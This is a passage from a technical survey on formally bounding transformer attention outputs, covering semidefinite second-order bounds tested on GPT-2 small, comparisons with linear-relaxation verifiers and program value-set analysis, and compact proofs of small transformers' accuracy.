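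With more unknowns, the matrix has a row and a column for each unknown and an entry for the product of every pair. Requiring the matrix to be positive semidefinite restricts all the products jointly. For the score with four sign choices, this gives an upper bound of $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.83$, between the true maximum of 2 and the interval bound of 4. For sums of products like this one, over boxes centred on zero, the bound is at most 1.783 times the true maximum.

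Raghunathan and colleagues point out that their relaxation's advantage comes entirely from reasoning about ReLUs jointly. The usual linear relaxation is tighter for a single ReLU, but theirs becomes tighter when a layer contains several.

For attention, Ataei's unknowns are the changes to all the tokens and all the attention weights. The matrix, called a moment matrix, then includes products of a query change and a key change, which make the scores linear, and products of a weight and its own token's change, which make the output linear.

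In the two-key example the output is $a - 2p$, where $a$ is the first weight and $p$ stands for the product $at$. Reaching the false maximum of 0.615 would require $a = 0.5125$ and $p = -0.05125$. That weight requires $t = 0.1$, so $(1-a)t$, which equals $t - p$, would have to be about 0.151. But $(1-a)t$ can be at most $0.4875 \cdot 0.1 \approx 0.049$. The relaxation includes this constraint, so it excludes the combination. Ataei solved the relaxation for this family of examples and got the true maximum, up to the solver's numerical precision.

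### The exponential and its secant

The relaxation must also connect the weights to the scores. Ataei uses the logarithm of each weight, $g_j = s_j - \log \sum_l e^{s_l}$, so that $a_j = e^{g_j}$. The solver needs a convex region that contains this curve, which Ataei builds in three steps:

1. The points on or above the curve, where $a_j \ge e^{g_j}$, already form a convex region. Solvers can impose this condition exactly with a type of constraint called an exponential cone.
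2. The points below the curve don't form a convex region. For the upper limit, Ataei therefore uses the secant, the straight line joining the ends of the curve over the possible range of $g_j$.
3. The weights must sum to one.

Only the second step introduces approximation error. In the example with three keys and scores of 2, 0 and 0, each score can change by up to 0.5 in either direction, so the first weight lies between 0.576 and 0.909. The secant is at most 0.019 above the curve. If the scores can change by only 0.05, the maximum gap falls to 0.00018, about a hundred times smaller.

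A relaxed weight may therefore exceed the value on the curve by some $d_j$. Because the weights still sum to one, this excess comes at the expense of all the keys, in proportion to their softmax weights. The output changes by

$$\sum_j d_j\,(h_j - \bar h),$$

where $\bar h$ is the average value under the softmax weights. Only keys with above-average values can raise the bound, so slack on a key with a low value does no harm.

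The relaxation's slack has two other sources. The matrix may contain products of query and key changes that no input produces, which shifts the scores slightly. It may also contain products of a weight and its token's change that no input produces. Ataei proves that each of the three contributions to the slack is at most of order $\rho^2$, so the bound is second-order. The guarantee depends on the sizes of the token vectors and the head's matrices, but not directly on the number of keys or dimensions.

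The last contribution stays small only because of a constraint on the squares of the weights. If a weight $a$ lies between $a^{\text{lo}}$ and $a^{\text{hi}}$, then $(a - a^{\text{lo}})(a^{\text{hi}} - a) \ge 0$, and expanding this product gives a linear condition on the variable that stands for $a^2$. In Ataei's measurements on small synthetic heads, the slack with this constraint was proportional to the radius raised to a power between 2.00 and 2.02, depending on the kind of head. With the weaker constraint $a^2 \le a$ instead, the power was between 1.10 and 1.35.

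The relaxation can't do better than second order in general. If the first key in the two-key example moves in a disc instead of along a line, with its score changing in one direction and its value in the other, the slack is proportional to $\rho^2$. In a numerical check, the slack was between 0.0080 and 0.0122 times $\rho^2$.

### A sum of separate maxima

Linear relaxation bounds each nonlinear operation with its own plane and then adds the results. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) found that this kind of approach has limits for ReLU networks. They used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds that a broad class of such relaxations allows, and these were not much closer to the results of attacks than the bounds of existing, faster verifiers. Ataei identifies a similar barrier for the curved part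 of a function, which remains after subtracting its value and slope at the original input.

The simplest case is $x^2 + y^2$, where the point $(x, y)$ lies in a disc of radius $\rho$ centred at the origin. The maximum is $\rho^2$. A verifier that relaxes one operation at a time bounds $x^2$ from above by a line over $[-\rho, \rho]$. That line must be at least $\rho^2$ at both ends, so it is also at least $\rho^2$ at $x = 0$. The same is true of the line for $y^2$. Since the centre of the disc is an admissible input, the combined bound is at least $2\rho^2$.

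Choosing different slopes doesn't help, because if a line lies above a square at both ends of the interval, its height at the midpoint is at least the average of the square's values at those ends. With $n$ squares instead of two, the bound is at least $n\rho^2$, but the true maximum is still $\rho^2$, because the inputs that maximize one square set the others to zero. A moment matrix avoids this by directly limiting the sum of the squares to $\rho^2$.

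In GPT-2 small, layer normalization computes the variance of 768 coordinates. Relaxing each coordinate separately overestimates the variance's largest second-order term over a ball by a factor of 767.

The argument also limits how tightly a single plane can bound a product. For $q = 2 + e$ and $k = 2 - e$ with $e$ in $[-r, r]$, the true maximum of $qk$ is 4, but any single plane above the product gives an upper bound of at least $4 + r^2$. Liu and colleagues' average of two planes gave exactly $4 + r^2$, so optimizing the planes further could not have improved it.

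For a network with several layers, Ataei's floor depends on the slopes in later layers, but its leading term doesn't, provided those slopes approach the network's true derivatives as the radius shrinks. Splitting the input set can still lower the floor, because each part then has narrower ranges.

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a ReLU verifier that uses a small part of the semidefinite approach, shows how much such losses can matter in practice. Linear bound propagation builds its lines for a box even when the inputs lie in a ball. In $n$ dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around a ball are $\sqrt n$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. SDP-CROWN takes the slopes from ordinary bound propagation and uses the shape of the ball to tighten the constant term, with only one extra parameter per layer.

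On an image network with 65,000 neurons, α-CROWN verified 2.5% of the test images and SDP-CROWN verified 63.5%, in 73 seconds per image. A simpler method, which multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance, verified 47.5%. Chiu and colleagues tested networks without attention, so it is unclear how much a similar correction would help a transformer.

### Tests on GPT-2 small

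Ataei tested the bounds on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using the same texts and balls as the earlier measurements of attention weights. The five texts had 19 to 22 tokens each. The reading positions were the fifth, ninth and thirteenth tokens, so each head could attend to at most 13 tokens. The direction $c$ was the direction of the head's output on the unperturbed text. Radii are again given as fractions of each token vector's length.

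These balls surround the vectors a head receives after layer normalization, so the tests avoid the division that made standard transformers hard for the first verifier. In later layers, the balls also don't correspond to any particular set of changes to the text.

The relative gap divides the slack by the range over which the output moves. The second-order column uses the smaller of the two bounds, and a search for the highest output supplies the reference:

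| Radius | Cases | Median relative gap, second-order | Median relative gap, first-order | Second-order gap at most 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 720 | 0.0093 | 0.205 | 100% |
| 0.002 | 720 | 0.019 | 0.213 | 100% |
| 0.005 | 720 | 0.048 | 0.233 | 88% |
| 0.01 | 2,160 | 0.135 | 0.322 | 37% |
| 0.02 | 2,160 | 0.212 | 0.349 | 24% |

The three smallest radii use only the fifth token as the reading position, so the jump between 0.005 and 0.01 partly reflects longer contexts. At the fifth token alone, the gap at a radius of 0.01 is 0.098. Over the three smallest radii, the slack for a given head, text and position grew as the radius to a median power of 2.04, close to the predicted 2. The first-order bound's slack grew as the radius to the power of 1.06.

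The second-order bound works well only for very small changes because the attention scores in GPT-2 small are so sensitive. The radius typically has to be below 0.4% of a token's length to keep each weight's highest possible value within about 2.7 times its lowest. At 1%, several keys compete for attention in most cases, and every method Ataei tried on synthetic heads was loose under those conditions. Heads with one dominant key would be easy to bound at any radius, but only two of the 6,480 cases have a certified dominant key.

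The formula for misplaced weight predicts that slack on low-valued keys doesn't matter. Ataei checked this by comparing the gap with the total slack in the secants. The rank correlation was 0.76, and it rose to 0.91 when Ataei weighted each key's slack by how far its value could exceed the lowest output found.

When the query varies, the reference in the table is only the best output that a search could find, so the true gap might be smaller. When the query is fixed, the exact method gives the true maximum. At the fifth token, the median relative gap was then 0.0039 at a radius of 0.002 and 0.048 at 0.02. The search came very close to the exact maximum in all 2,880 of these cases, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that it is also reliable when the query varies.

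This type of solver can make numerical errors. In 230 of 60,154 cases in a preliminary run, it reported a value lower than an output the head could produce, so that value wasn't a sound bound. Ataei therefore computes a separate bound that remains valid even when the solver's solution is imprecise, and adds an allowance for rounding. This typically raises the result by only $2 \times 10^{-7}$. Ataei notes that the allowance is generous, but that a fully rigorous proof would need interval arithmetic.

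### Comparison with CROWN and α-CROWN

Ataei ran both linear relaxation methods on the same heads and balls, using a library that bounds the softmax with Wei and colleagues' convex bounds. The results are again median relative gaps, for the fifth token:

| Query and radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.172 | 0.0039 |
| Fixed, 0.02 | 0.255 | 0.199 | 0.215 | 0.048 |
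| Varying, 0.001 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.205 | 0.0093 |
| Varying, 0.002 | 0.186 | 0.159 | 0.213 | 0.019 |
| Varying, 0.005 | 0.636 | 0.527 | 0.233 | 0.048 |
| Varying, 0.01 | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.269 | 0.098 |

The second-order bound was the tightest in all 5,760 cases. With a fixed query, it was about 4 to 5 times tighter than the linear methods at every radius. With a varying query, it was 7.8 times tighter than CROWN at a radius of 0.001, rising to 22 times at 0.01.

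CROWN's slack also shrank roughly with the square of the radius, or slightly faster, although nobody has proved that it must. Linear relaxation keeps part of the connection between a token's score and its value, which the first-order bound discards entirely. CROWN is therefore both fast and tighter than the first-order bound at the smallest radii, but with a varying query it becomes looser at a radius somewhere between 0.002 and 0.005.

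Optimizing the slopes for longer had almost no effect. On one of the texts, Ataei ran α-CROWN for between 20 and 500 steps, and the median ratio of its gap to the second-order bound's gap changed by less than 0.1%. The floor for single operations predicts this kind of result but doesn't fully explain the comparison, because the theorem applies only to the curved part of a function and a head's output also has a linear part.

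CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per case and α-CROWN 0.2 to 0.7 seconds. The second-order bound took a median of 10 seconds with a fixed query and 22 seconds with a varying one.

### Splitting score intervals

When the second-order bound is too loose, the verifier can apply branch-and-bound to the scores. It picks a key, splits that key's score interval in half, and bounds each half. In each half, the weights have narrower ranges and the secants lie closer to the exponential. The verifier can drop a half if the bound there is no higher than an output it has already found, or if the solver proves that the half contains no inputs.

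Ataei's version splits whole scores and solves the semidefinite problem again for each part, whereas GenBaB, the verifier by Shi and colleagues, splits the inputs of individual nonlinear operations.

Splitting the key with the most slack can waste effort, because that key may have a low value and no effect on the bound. Ataei's alternative uses the formula that guarantees second-order accuracy to compute the guaranteed slack of both halves of every possible split, without running the solver. It then chooses the split whose worse half has the least guaranteed slack.

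Ataei allowed 24 solver runs per head for one text and the fifth token. At a radius of 0.01, splitting the key with the most slack reduced the median relative gap over all 144 heads from 0.087 to 0.020. On 72 of these heads, the formula gave a median of 0.013, compared with 0.029 for the simpler rule. At a radius of 0.002, splitting reduced the gap of the 24 hardest heads from 0.037 to 0.0049.

Splitting scores can't remove all the slack when the query varies. False products of query and key changes can remain even if every score interval is tiny, and only the size of the perturbation limits their effect. When the query is fixed, these products don't arise, and repeated splitting reduces the slack to zero.

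### Longer texts and more layers

The moment matrix needs a row for every coordinate of every token. A head in GPT-2 small reads each token through a query, a key and a value vector of 64 numbers each, so Ataei can replace the 768 coordinates with 192 without changing the bound. Even so, the computation grows quickly with the number of tokens:

| Tokens visible to the head | Rows in the matrix | Median time |
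|---|---|---|
| 5 | 965 | 22 s |
| 9 | 1,737 | 115 s |
| 13 | 2,509 | 382 s |

These times are for one head, one reading position and one direction, without splitting. With 24 runs of the solver, five tokens would take about nine minutes and 13 tokens about two and a half hours. A text of 1,000 tokens would need a matrix with 193,000 rows.

Ataei's proof of second-order accuracy uses only small parts of the matrix, each containing the query, one key and that key's weight. A verifier could therefore require only these parts to be positive semidefinite, so its computation would grow in proportion to the number of keys. The accuracy guarantee would still hold, but the bound could be looser, and Ataei hasn't measured by how much.

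Bounding a whole network would also require following a perturbation through the layers before a head. Ataei tested one step of this by perturbing a token at the input of a transformer block and measuring the curved part of the effect on a head in the next block, which is what remains after subtracting the linear part. Over 132 cases, with perturbation radii of at most 0.2% of a token's length, the sum of the separate maxima of the block's operations overestimated the true second-order maximum by a median factor of 140. At radii up to 0.1%, CROWN's bound was between 1.26 and 2.34 times that sum.

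About a factor of 11 comes from operations that reach their maxima at different inputs, as in the example with the disc. Another factor of about 14 arises because separate bounds can't cancel terms of opposite sign, and because two quantities multiplied together often respond to different changes in the input. A moment matrix for the whole block could in principle avoid these losses, but Ataei has built one only for single heads.

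## What the two kinds of analysis share and where they differ

Value-set analysis and the bounds on attention are both used to determine what a read can return when the input decides where to read. Value-set analysis is 13 years older than the transformer, and attention verifiers grew out of work on simpler neural networks, so a comparison has to be based on specific cases rather than a shared history.

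Both kinds of analysis over-approximate the place of the read and its contents, then combine the two, which can lose the relation between them.

### Addresses and contents that don't belong together

Suppose a program takes one of two branches. One branch sets `i` to 0 and stores 5 in `a[0]` and 9 in `a[1]`. The other sets `i` to 1 and stores 9 in `a[0]` and 5 in `a[1]`. Either way, `x = a[i]` then sets `x` to 5. Where the branches meet, value-set analysis has 1[0,1] for the index and 4[5,9] for each element, so its result for `x` is 5 or 9. The false 9 comes from pairing the index of one branch with the contents of the other.

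In Ataei's two-key example, a token's score rises as its value falls, so its highest weight and highest value never occur together. The first-order bound combines the two and gives an upper limit of 0.615, although the output never exceeds 0.585. The false 9 in the program example comes from the same mistake, but with two branches instead of a continuous range.

The program's loss of precision is easier to repair. One split makes the answer exact, because the analysis finds 5 on each branch if it follows the two separately up to the read. Ataei's token moves along a line, with position $t$ between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. Splitting the line at 0 lowers the bound from 0.615 to 0.600, and splitting the worse half again lowers it to 0.5925. Each split halves the slack, but some always remains, because even a short piece of the line contains many pairs of score and value. The same happens when a verifier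 splits score intervals, unless it can also represent the link between score and value.

Both fields recover some of the lost relations by keeping a second description alongside the first. The linear equations that support value-set analysis don't cover memory, so they can't relate an index to the contents of an array. Ataei's matrix of products, however, includes the relation needed in the two-key example.

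Procedure calls cause a further loss of precision in program analysis. In the 2004 version of value-set analysis, Balakrishnan and Reps join the values of each argument separately over all of a procedure's callers. If one caller passes an array of 5 elements and the number 5, and another passes an array of 50 elements and the number 50, the analysis also includes the case of the short array with the number 50. A correct procedure then appears to write past the end of the array. Balakrishnan and Reps planned to reduce this loss by tracking which calls led to the procedure.

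A transformer also reuses each head at every position of the text. Attention verifiers avoid the corresponding loss by computing a separate score box for each reading position, as if every call had its own copy of the procedure. This is feasible because the number of positions is fixed in advance.

### Keys that could score highest

A set of addresses usually excludes most of memory, whereas softmax gives every visible key some weight. The nearest counterpart to a set of addresses is the set of keys that could score highest. Given a score box, key $j$ belongs to this set if

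$$s_j^{\text{hi}} \ge s_l^{\text{lo}} \quad \text{for every other key } l .$$

Under hard attention, where the highest-scoring key gets all the weight, these are the positions the head could read.

In the three-key example, the first score lies in $[2-r,\ 2+r]$ and the other two lie in $[-r,\ r]$. Only the first key could score highest when $r < 1$, but any of the three could when $r \ge 1$. Like a set of addresses, the set of keys that could score highest may be too large. For example, if the scores are $2+t$, $t$ and $t$, the first key always scores highest, but the score box allows any of the three to do so once $t$ can move by 1 in either direction.

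Unlike a set of addresses, the set doesn't give a sound bound by itself. At $r = 0.5$ it contains only the first key, whose value is 1, yet the output can be as low as 0.364. A bound also has to allow for the weight on the excluded keys. Let $L$ be the highest of all the lower score bounds, and suppose that $m$ excluded keys always score at least $g$ below $L$. Some key always scores at least $L$, so the excluded keys together receive at most

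$$\frac{m\,e^{-g}}{1 + m\,e^{-g}}$$

of the weight. If only one key remains, $g$ is its margin and this is the earlier bound for a dominant key.

At $r = 0.5$, two excluded keys score at least 1 below the first, so together they can receive up to 0.424 of the weight. If all of it goes to the value $-1$, the output is $0.576 - 0.424 = 0.152$. This is a sound lower bound, though much looser than 0.364.

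The number of excluded keys also matters. If the scores of 1,000 keys stay at least 5 below $L$, the formula's bound on their combined weight is still 87%. In a program, cells outside the set of addresses contribute nothing to the read, however many there are.

The two kinds of analysis also overapproximate in different places. An analysis of a program's read can find the correct minimum and maximum and still include values between them that cannot occur. An attention output varies continuously over a ball or box of inputs, so it takes every value between its minimum and maximum. Any excess in its interval therefore lies below the true minimum or above the true maximum, and strides would not help.

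### What happens as inputs vary more

Neither analysis necessarily loses precision as the inputs vary more. Enlarging the set of inputs can only widen the true range of outputs or leave it unchanged, but the slack (the gap between the computed bounds and the true range) can grow, shrink or stay at zero.

In the three-key example with values 1, 0 and $-1$ and independent scores, the exact range grows as follows. The last column gives the slack in the lower bound when a verifier bounds the first and third weights separately:

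| $r$ | Keys that could score highest | Exact output range | Slack with separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | first | [0.364, 0.864] | 0.033 |
| 1 | all three | [0, 0.947] | 0.135 |
| 2 | all three | [−0.750, 0.993] | 0.054 |
| 3 | all three | [−0.962, 0.999] | 0.009 |

As $r$ grows, the exact range approaches $[-1, 1]$. An interval analysis gives the same range when a program may read any of three cells holding 1, 0 and $-1$. The exact score-box solver has no slack at any $r$, because every combination of scores in the box can occur here. With separate weights, the slack peaks near $r = 1$ and then shrinks toward zero, since the true minimum and the bound both approach $-1$.

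At large $r$ the bound is therefore accurate but implies little more than that the output is an average of the stored values. Some methods do not guarantee even this. With the values 11, 10 and 9, the true range tends to $[9, 11]$, but the simple interval rule's bound tends to $[0, 30]$ because each weight's interval tends to $[0, 1]$. Its slack grows toward 9 at the lower end and 19 at the upper end.

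Dependent scores can give quite different results. If the scores are $2+t$, $t$ and $t$, the output is always 0.680, but the score box still gives the ranges in the table. The bound therefore widens only because of slack, which for the lower bound is 0.316 at $r = 0.5$, 0.680 at $r = 1$ and 1.430 at $r = 2$.

If the scores are instead $2+t$, $t$ and $-t$, slack disappears at one end and grows at the other:

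| $r$ | True range | Slack in score-box lower bound | Slack in score-box upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | [0.421, 0.802] | 0.056 | 0.062 |
| 1 | [0, 0.851] | 0 | 0.096 |
| 2 | [−0.750, 0.877] | 0 | 0.116 |

For $r \ge 1$, the worst corner of the box has the first two scores at their lower ends and the third at its upper end. Setting $t = -r$ produces exactly these scores, so the lower bound is exact. The best corner has the first score at its upper end and the second at its lower end, which can't happen because the two scores move together.

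For a given amount of variation, slack also depends on how strongly one key dominates. If the first of the scores $2+t$, $t$ and $t$ is raised to $6+t$, with $r = 0.5$ as before, the score width stays at 1 but the margin rises from 1 to 5. The slack in the lower bound then falls from 0.316 to 0.013.

For small perturbations of GPT-2 small, Ataei's second-order bound lost precision as expected, with its slack growing faster than the output's range. But falling certification rates alone don't show that slack is growing. For example, with independent scores, a verifier using the exact bound, which has no slack, can prove that the three-key output is nonnegative only up to $r = 1$. Beyond that it fails because the output can be negative.

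Similar counterexamples occur in program analysis. A pointer that can be 0 or 100 has the strided interval 100[0,100], which is exact. If it can also be 4, the interval becomes 4[0,100], which includes 23 values the pointer can't take. If it can be any multiple of 4 from 0 to 100, the interval is still 4[0,100], but it is now exact.

Widening can produce a smaller result from a larger set of inputs. If a variable starts at 0 or 1 and a loop repeatedly sets it to 0, 1 or 2, its upper bound rises from 1 to 2 after the first round, and the analysis widens that bound to infinity unless a loop condition limits the widening. If the variable may also start at 2, its range doesn't change during the loop, and the analysis keeps the exact answer, [0, 2].

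### Loops, layers and writes

Value-set analysis needs widening because a loop may run any number of times. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a verifier can compute separate bounds for each layer without widening, but the bounds get looser with depth as approximation error accumulates.

Both programs and transformers have operations that can restore a lost bound. In a program, a comparison such as `i < 5` limits the index on the branch where it holds. In a transformer, standard layer normalization limits a vector's length, before the trained rescaling, to the square root of its dimension, which is about 27.7 in GPT-2 small. This limit is far too wide to prove robustness, but it holds for every input, so a verifier can use it even when its earlier bounds have become useless.

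A language model generates text in a loop, adding each new token to the next input. The attention verifiers in the earlier sections bound a single pass through the network, so they don't cover this loop.

Programs also write through computed addresses, so value-set analysis must make weak updates to every cell the write might reach. An attention head reads from positions that depend on the input, but it adds the result to the vector at its own position, which is known in advance. Uncertainty about where it read spreads to other positions only when they attend to that vector in a later layer.

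Splitting a program without loops eventually ends, because the program has finitely many paths. There may be too many to follow, so BDA samples them. A range of scores can be split indefinitely, so a verifier for attention can only split until the slack is small enough to prove the property in question. An exception is a model with a small vocabulary, which has only finitely many inputs of a given length.

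### Every input of a small transformer

Value-set analysis aims to describe every run of a program. The robustness verifiers describe a small neighbourhood of one text, so a proof for one review guarantees nothing about another. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead proves lower bounds on a small transformer's accuracy over all its inputs.

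The model receives four integers between 0 and 63 and is trained to output the largest, so there are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. It has one attention layer with one head, vectors of 32 numbers, and no feed-forward layer or layer normalization. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such models from different random starting points, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from the model's weights and a theorem that this number never exceeds the model's accuracy, whatever the weights are. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of operations the program performs. The programs rely on an explanation of how the trained models work, but the theorem doesn't assume that the explanation is right, so a mistaken explanation can make the bound weak but not false.

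The head reads from the last token, but almost regardless of what that token is, a key's score rises by about 1.24 on average when its integer rises by 1. Each step up therefore multiplies the key's weight by about 3.4. The head then copies the integer it attends to, raising the model's output for that integer. Copying fails for the smallest integers, but this affects only about 0.01% of the sequences.

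On these averages, if the largest integer exceeds each of the other three by 5, its margin is about 6.2 and it receives over 99% of the weight. If it exceeds each of them by only 1, it receives about 53%. The largest integer is at least 5 above the rest in about three quarters of all sequences, so the head has one clearly dominant key on most inputs, unlike nearly all the heads Ataei tested in GPT-2 small.

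### Checking three tokens at a time

Running the model on every sequence proves its exact accuracy but takes an estimated $2^{47}$ operations. Gross and colleagues point out that a shortcut that allows any attention weights summing to one proves only a lower bound of 0% on accuracy, because the worst case puts no weight on the largest integer. To prove a better bound, the proof has to limit the weights to values that real sequences produce, or close to them.

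Their "cubic" proof uses a property of softmax to reduce the number of sequences. Fix the last token, the largest token and the positions it occupies, and a wrong answer that might win. Let $v_t$ be the amount by which reading token $t$ favours the wrong answer, and let $a_t + b_i$ be the score of token $t$ at position $i$. Leave aside the small contribution that positions make to what the head reads. The head's output then favours the wrong answer by more than $\theta$ exactly when

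$$\sum_i e^{a_{t_i} + b_i}\,(v_{t_i} - \theta) > 0 .$$

This test gave the exact worst case for a fixed query. A token's position contributes only the positive factor $e^{b_i}$, so the token with the largest $e^{a_t}(v_t - \theta)$ is the worst choice for every free position, and some worst-case sequence has that token in all of them. Gross and colleagues prove the same result by replacing one token at a time, and call such sequences pure.

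In the sequence 12, 40, 7, 30, the last token is 30 and the largest is 40. If the model passes the check for 12, 40, 12, 30 and for 7, 40, 7, 30, with the first three tokens of each in any order, it also gives the correct answer for the original sequence. The proof accounts for the positions' contribution to the output by always adding the largest value of that contribution.

A pure sequence has at most three distinct tokens, so the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, however long the sequence. Because the proof replaces whole tokens, it also keeps each token's score together with its value. It takes about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer than running the model on every sequence would take, and proves an average accuracy of 95.3%.

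### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues bound parts of the output that depend on two tokens at a time and add the bounds, instead of going through all combinations of three tokens. As with interval subtraction, this loses precision because two parts may reach their minima at different values of a token they share.

Let one part of the output be $y$ and the other $-y + z$, where $y$ is 0 or 10 and $z$ is 0 or 1. Their sum is $z$, whose minimum is 0, but minimizing the parts separately gives the looser bound $0 + (-10) = -10$. Gross and colleagues tighten this bound by averaging the second part over $z$, which gives $-y + 0.5$, and moving that average into the first part. The first part becomes 0.5 and the second becomes $z - 0.5$, whose minimum is $-0.5$, so the bounds now add up to 0. In their experiments, this step doubled the proved accuracy.

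They also simplify the table of scores between all pairs of tokens. Its largest component, which amounts to "attend to larger integers", is about 620 times the next one. A proof can use this component alone and bound the rest. Bounding the rest through its singular values, which measure the size of each component, gives a poor result. Softmax ignores a shift of all the scores in a row, so only differences within a row matter. If the remaining error is a matrix product $AB$, then

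$$\bigl|(AB)_{ij} - (AB)_{ik}\bigr| \;\le\; \sum_l |A_{il}|\, \max_{j',k'} |B_{lj'} - B_{lk'}| ,$$

which limits these differences without multiplying the matrices.

In total, Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. The following are averages over the 151 models:

| Proof strategy | Estimated operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Pure sequences (cubic) | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
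| Two tokens at a time, averages moved | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Two tokens at a time, averages not moved | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Simplified scores, row differences | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
| Simplified scores, singular values only | $2^{22}$ | 28.4% |

The first reduction in proof length, by a factor of four million, lowers the proved accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, and the next, by a factor of 16, lowers it by another 25 points. Part of this loss comes from sequences whose second-largest integer is close to the largest, which are counted as errors in the shorter proofs.

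Among proofs of the same kind and length, the bound tended to be tighter for models whose score table was closer to a single component. This suggests that a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound. Across different strategies, however, relying more on the explanation gave looser bounds, because those strategies also left out more detail.

The same strategies work for longer sequences, with newly trained models:

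| Tokens | Operations to run every sequence | Operations, cubic proof | Proved, cubic | Proved, two tokens at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $2^{47}$ | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | 70.2% |
| 5 | $2^{54}$ | $2^{26}$ | 94.1% | 70.5% |
| 10 | $2^{86}$ | $2^{28}$ | 91.4% | 67.4% |
| 20 | $2^{148}$ | $2^{29}$ | 88.4% | 56.1% |

Running every sequence of 20 tokens would take about $2^{70}$ times as much computation as training GPT-3, while the cubic proof takes less than two minutes. Between the first row and the last, the number of inputs grows by a factor of nearly $10^{29}$, and the cubic proof's slack grows from 4.6 to about 11 percentage points, if the true accuracy at 20 tokens is estimated from samples. This is further evidence that a larger set of inputs need not make a bound useless if the proof can use structure that all the inputs share.

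The proofs divide the inputs into groups and bound each group, so they can also give bounds when the sequences aren't equally likely. Like most of the attention verifiers, they assume real-number arithmetic and don't account for floating-point rounding, which Gross and colleagues left to later work.

Gross and colleagues identify accumulated error as the main obstacle to handling larger models. The score table is a product of several matrices. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude above the actual error, and the resulting accuracy bound was useless. Verifiers that relax one operation at a time lose precision in much the same way. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why small errors do not add up in a real network. They suggest estimating typical errors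 instead of worst-case ones, which would give up the guarantee.

### Work after the first compact proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later applied compact proofs to other small networks in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. These networks have no attention and combine two permutations of five objects. The program builds an idealized network from an explanation, computes the margin by which its correct answer outscores the others, and bounds how far the real network's outputs differ from the idealized ones. If the difference is too small to change which answer scores highest, the real network is also correct. The computation was three times as fast as trying all 14,400 pairs, and it proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks.

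Wu and colleagues also tested two earlier explanations of the same kind of network and could not obtain a useful bound from either. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs mainly as a way to judge how accurate and simple an explanation is.

Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025), in *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, proved another kind of statement about many inputs at once. For a given text, their algorithm tries to prove that adding any string up to a certain length leaves the model's output unchanged. The number of such strings grows exponentially with their length, while the algorithm's running time grows roughly as the cube of that length. They tested it on a one-layer transformer with layer normalization and a feed-forward layer, both of which the models of Gross and colleagues lack.

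In the original method, a person must write a new proof for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes deriving proofs from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes a model's internal vectors at many layers using one shared list of features. The proof tracks the error, which is the difference between the real vectors and this description, through the network. At each layer, it multiplies the previous error by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a distance, then adds the layer's own error.

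For a language model with 33 million parameters, the resulting bounds were informative within a single feed-forward layer but useless for the whole model. Much of the error arose because several features affected the same neuron. On average, the feature that contributed most to a neuron accounted for only 30% of the total size of all features' contributions. Training the crosscoder to concentrate these contributions raised the figure to 60%, and it still described the vectors almost as well, but the bounds for the whole model remained useless.

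*BlockCert* (2025) uses a similar formula to bound the difference between a transformer and a simplified copy:

$$\lVert \hat F(x) - F(x) \rVert \;\le\; \sum_i \varepsilon_i \prod_{j > i} L_j ,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the error of block $i$ and $L_j$ is the largest factor by which block $j$ can stretch a distance. A formal proof in the Lean proof assistant covers the formula. For real models, however, the errors come from measurements on recorded inputs, and some of the stretch factors are assumptions. *BlockCert* therefore claims no guarantee over all inputs of a real language model.
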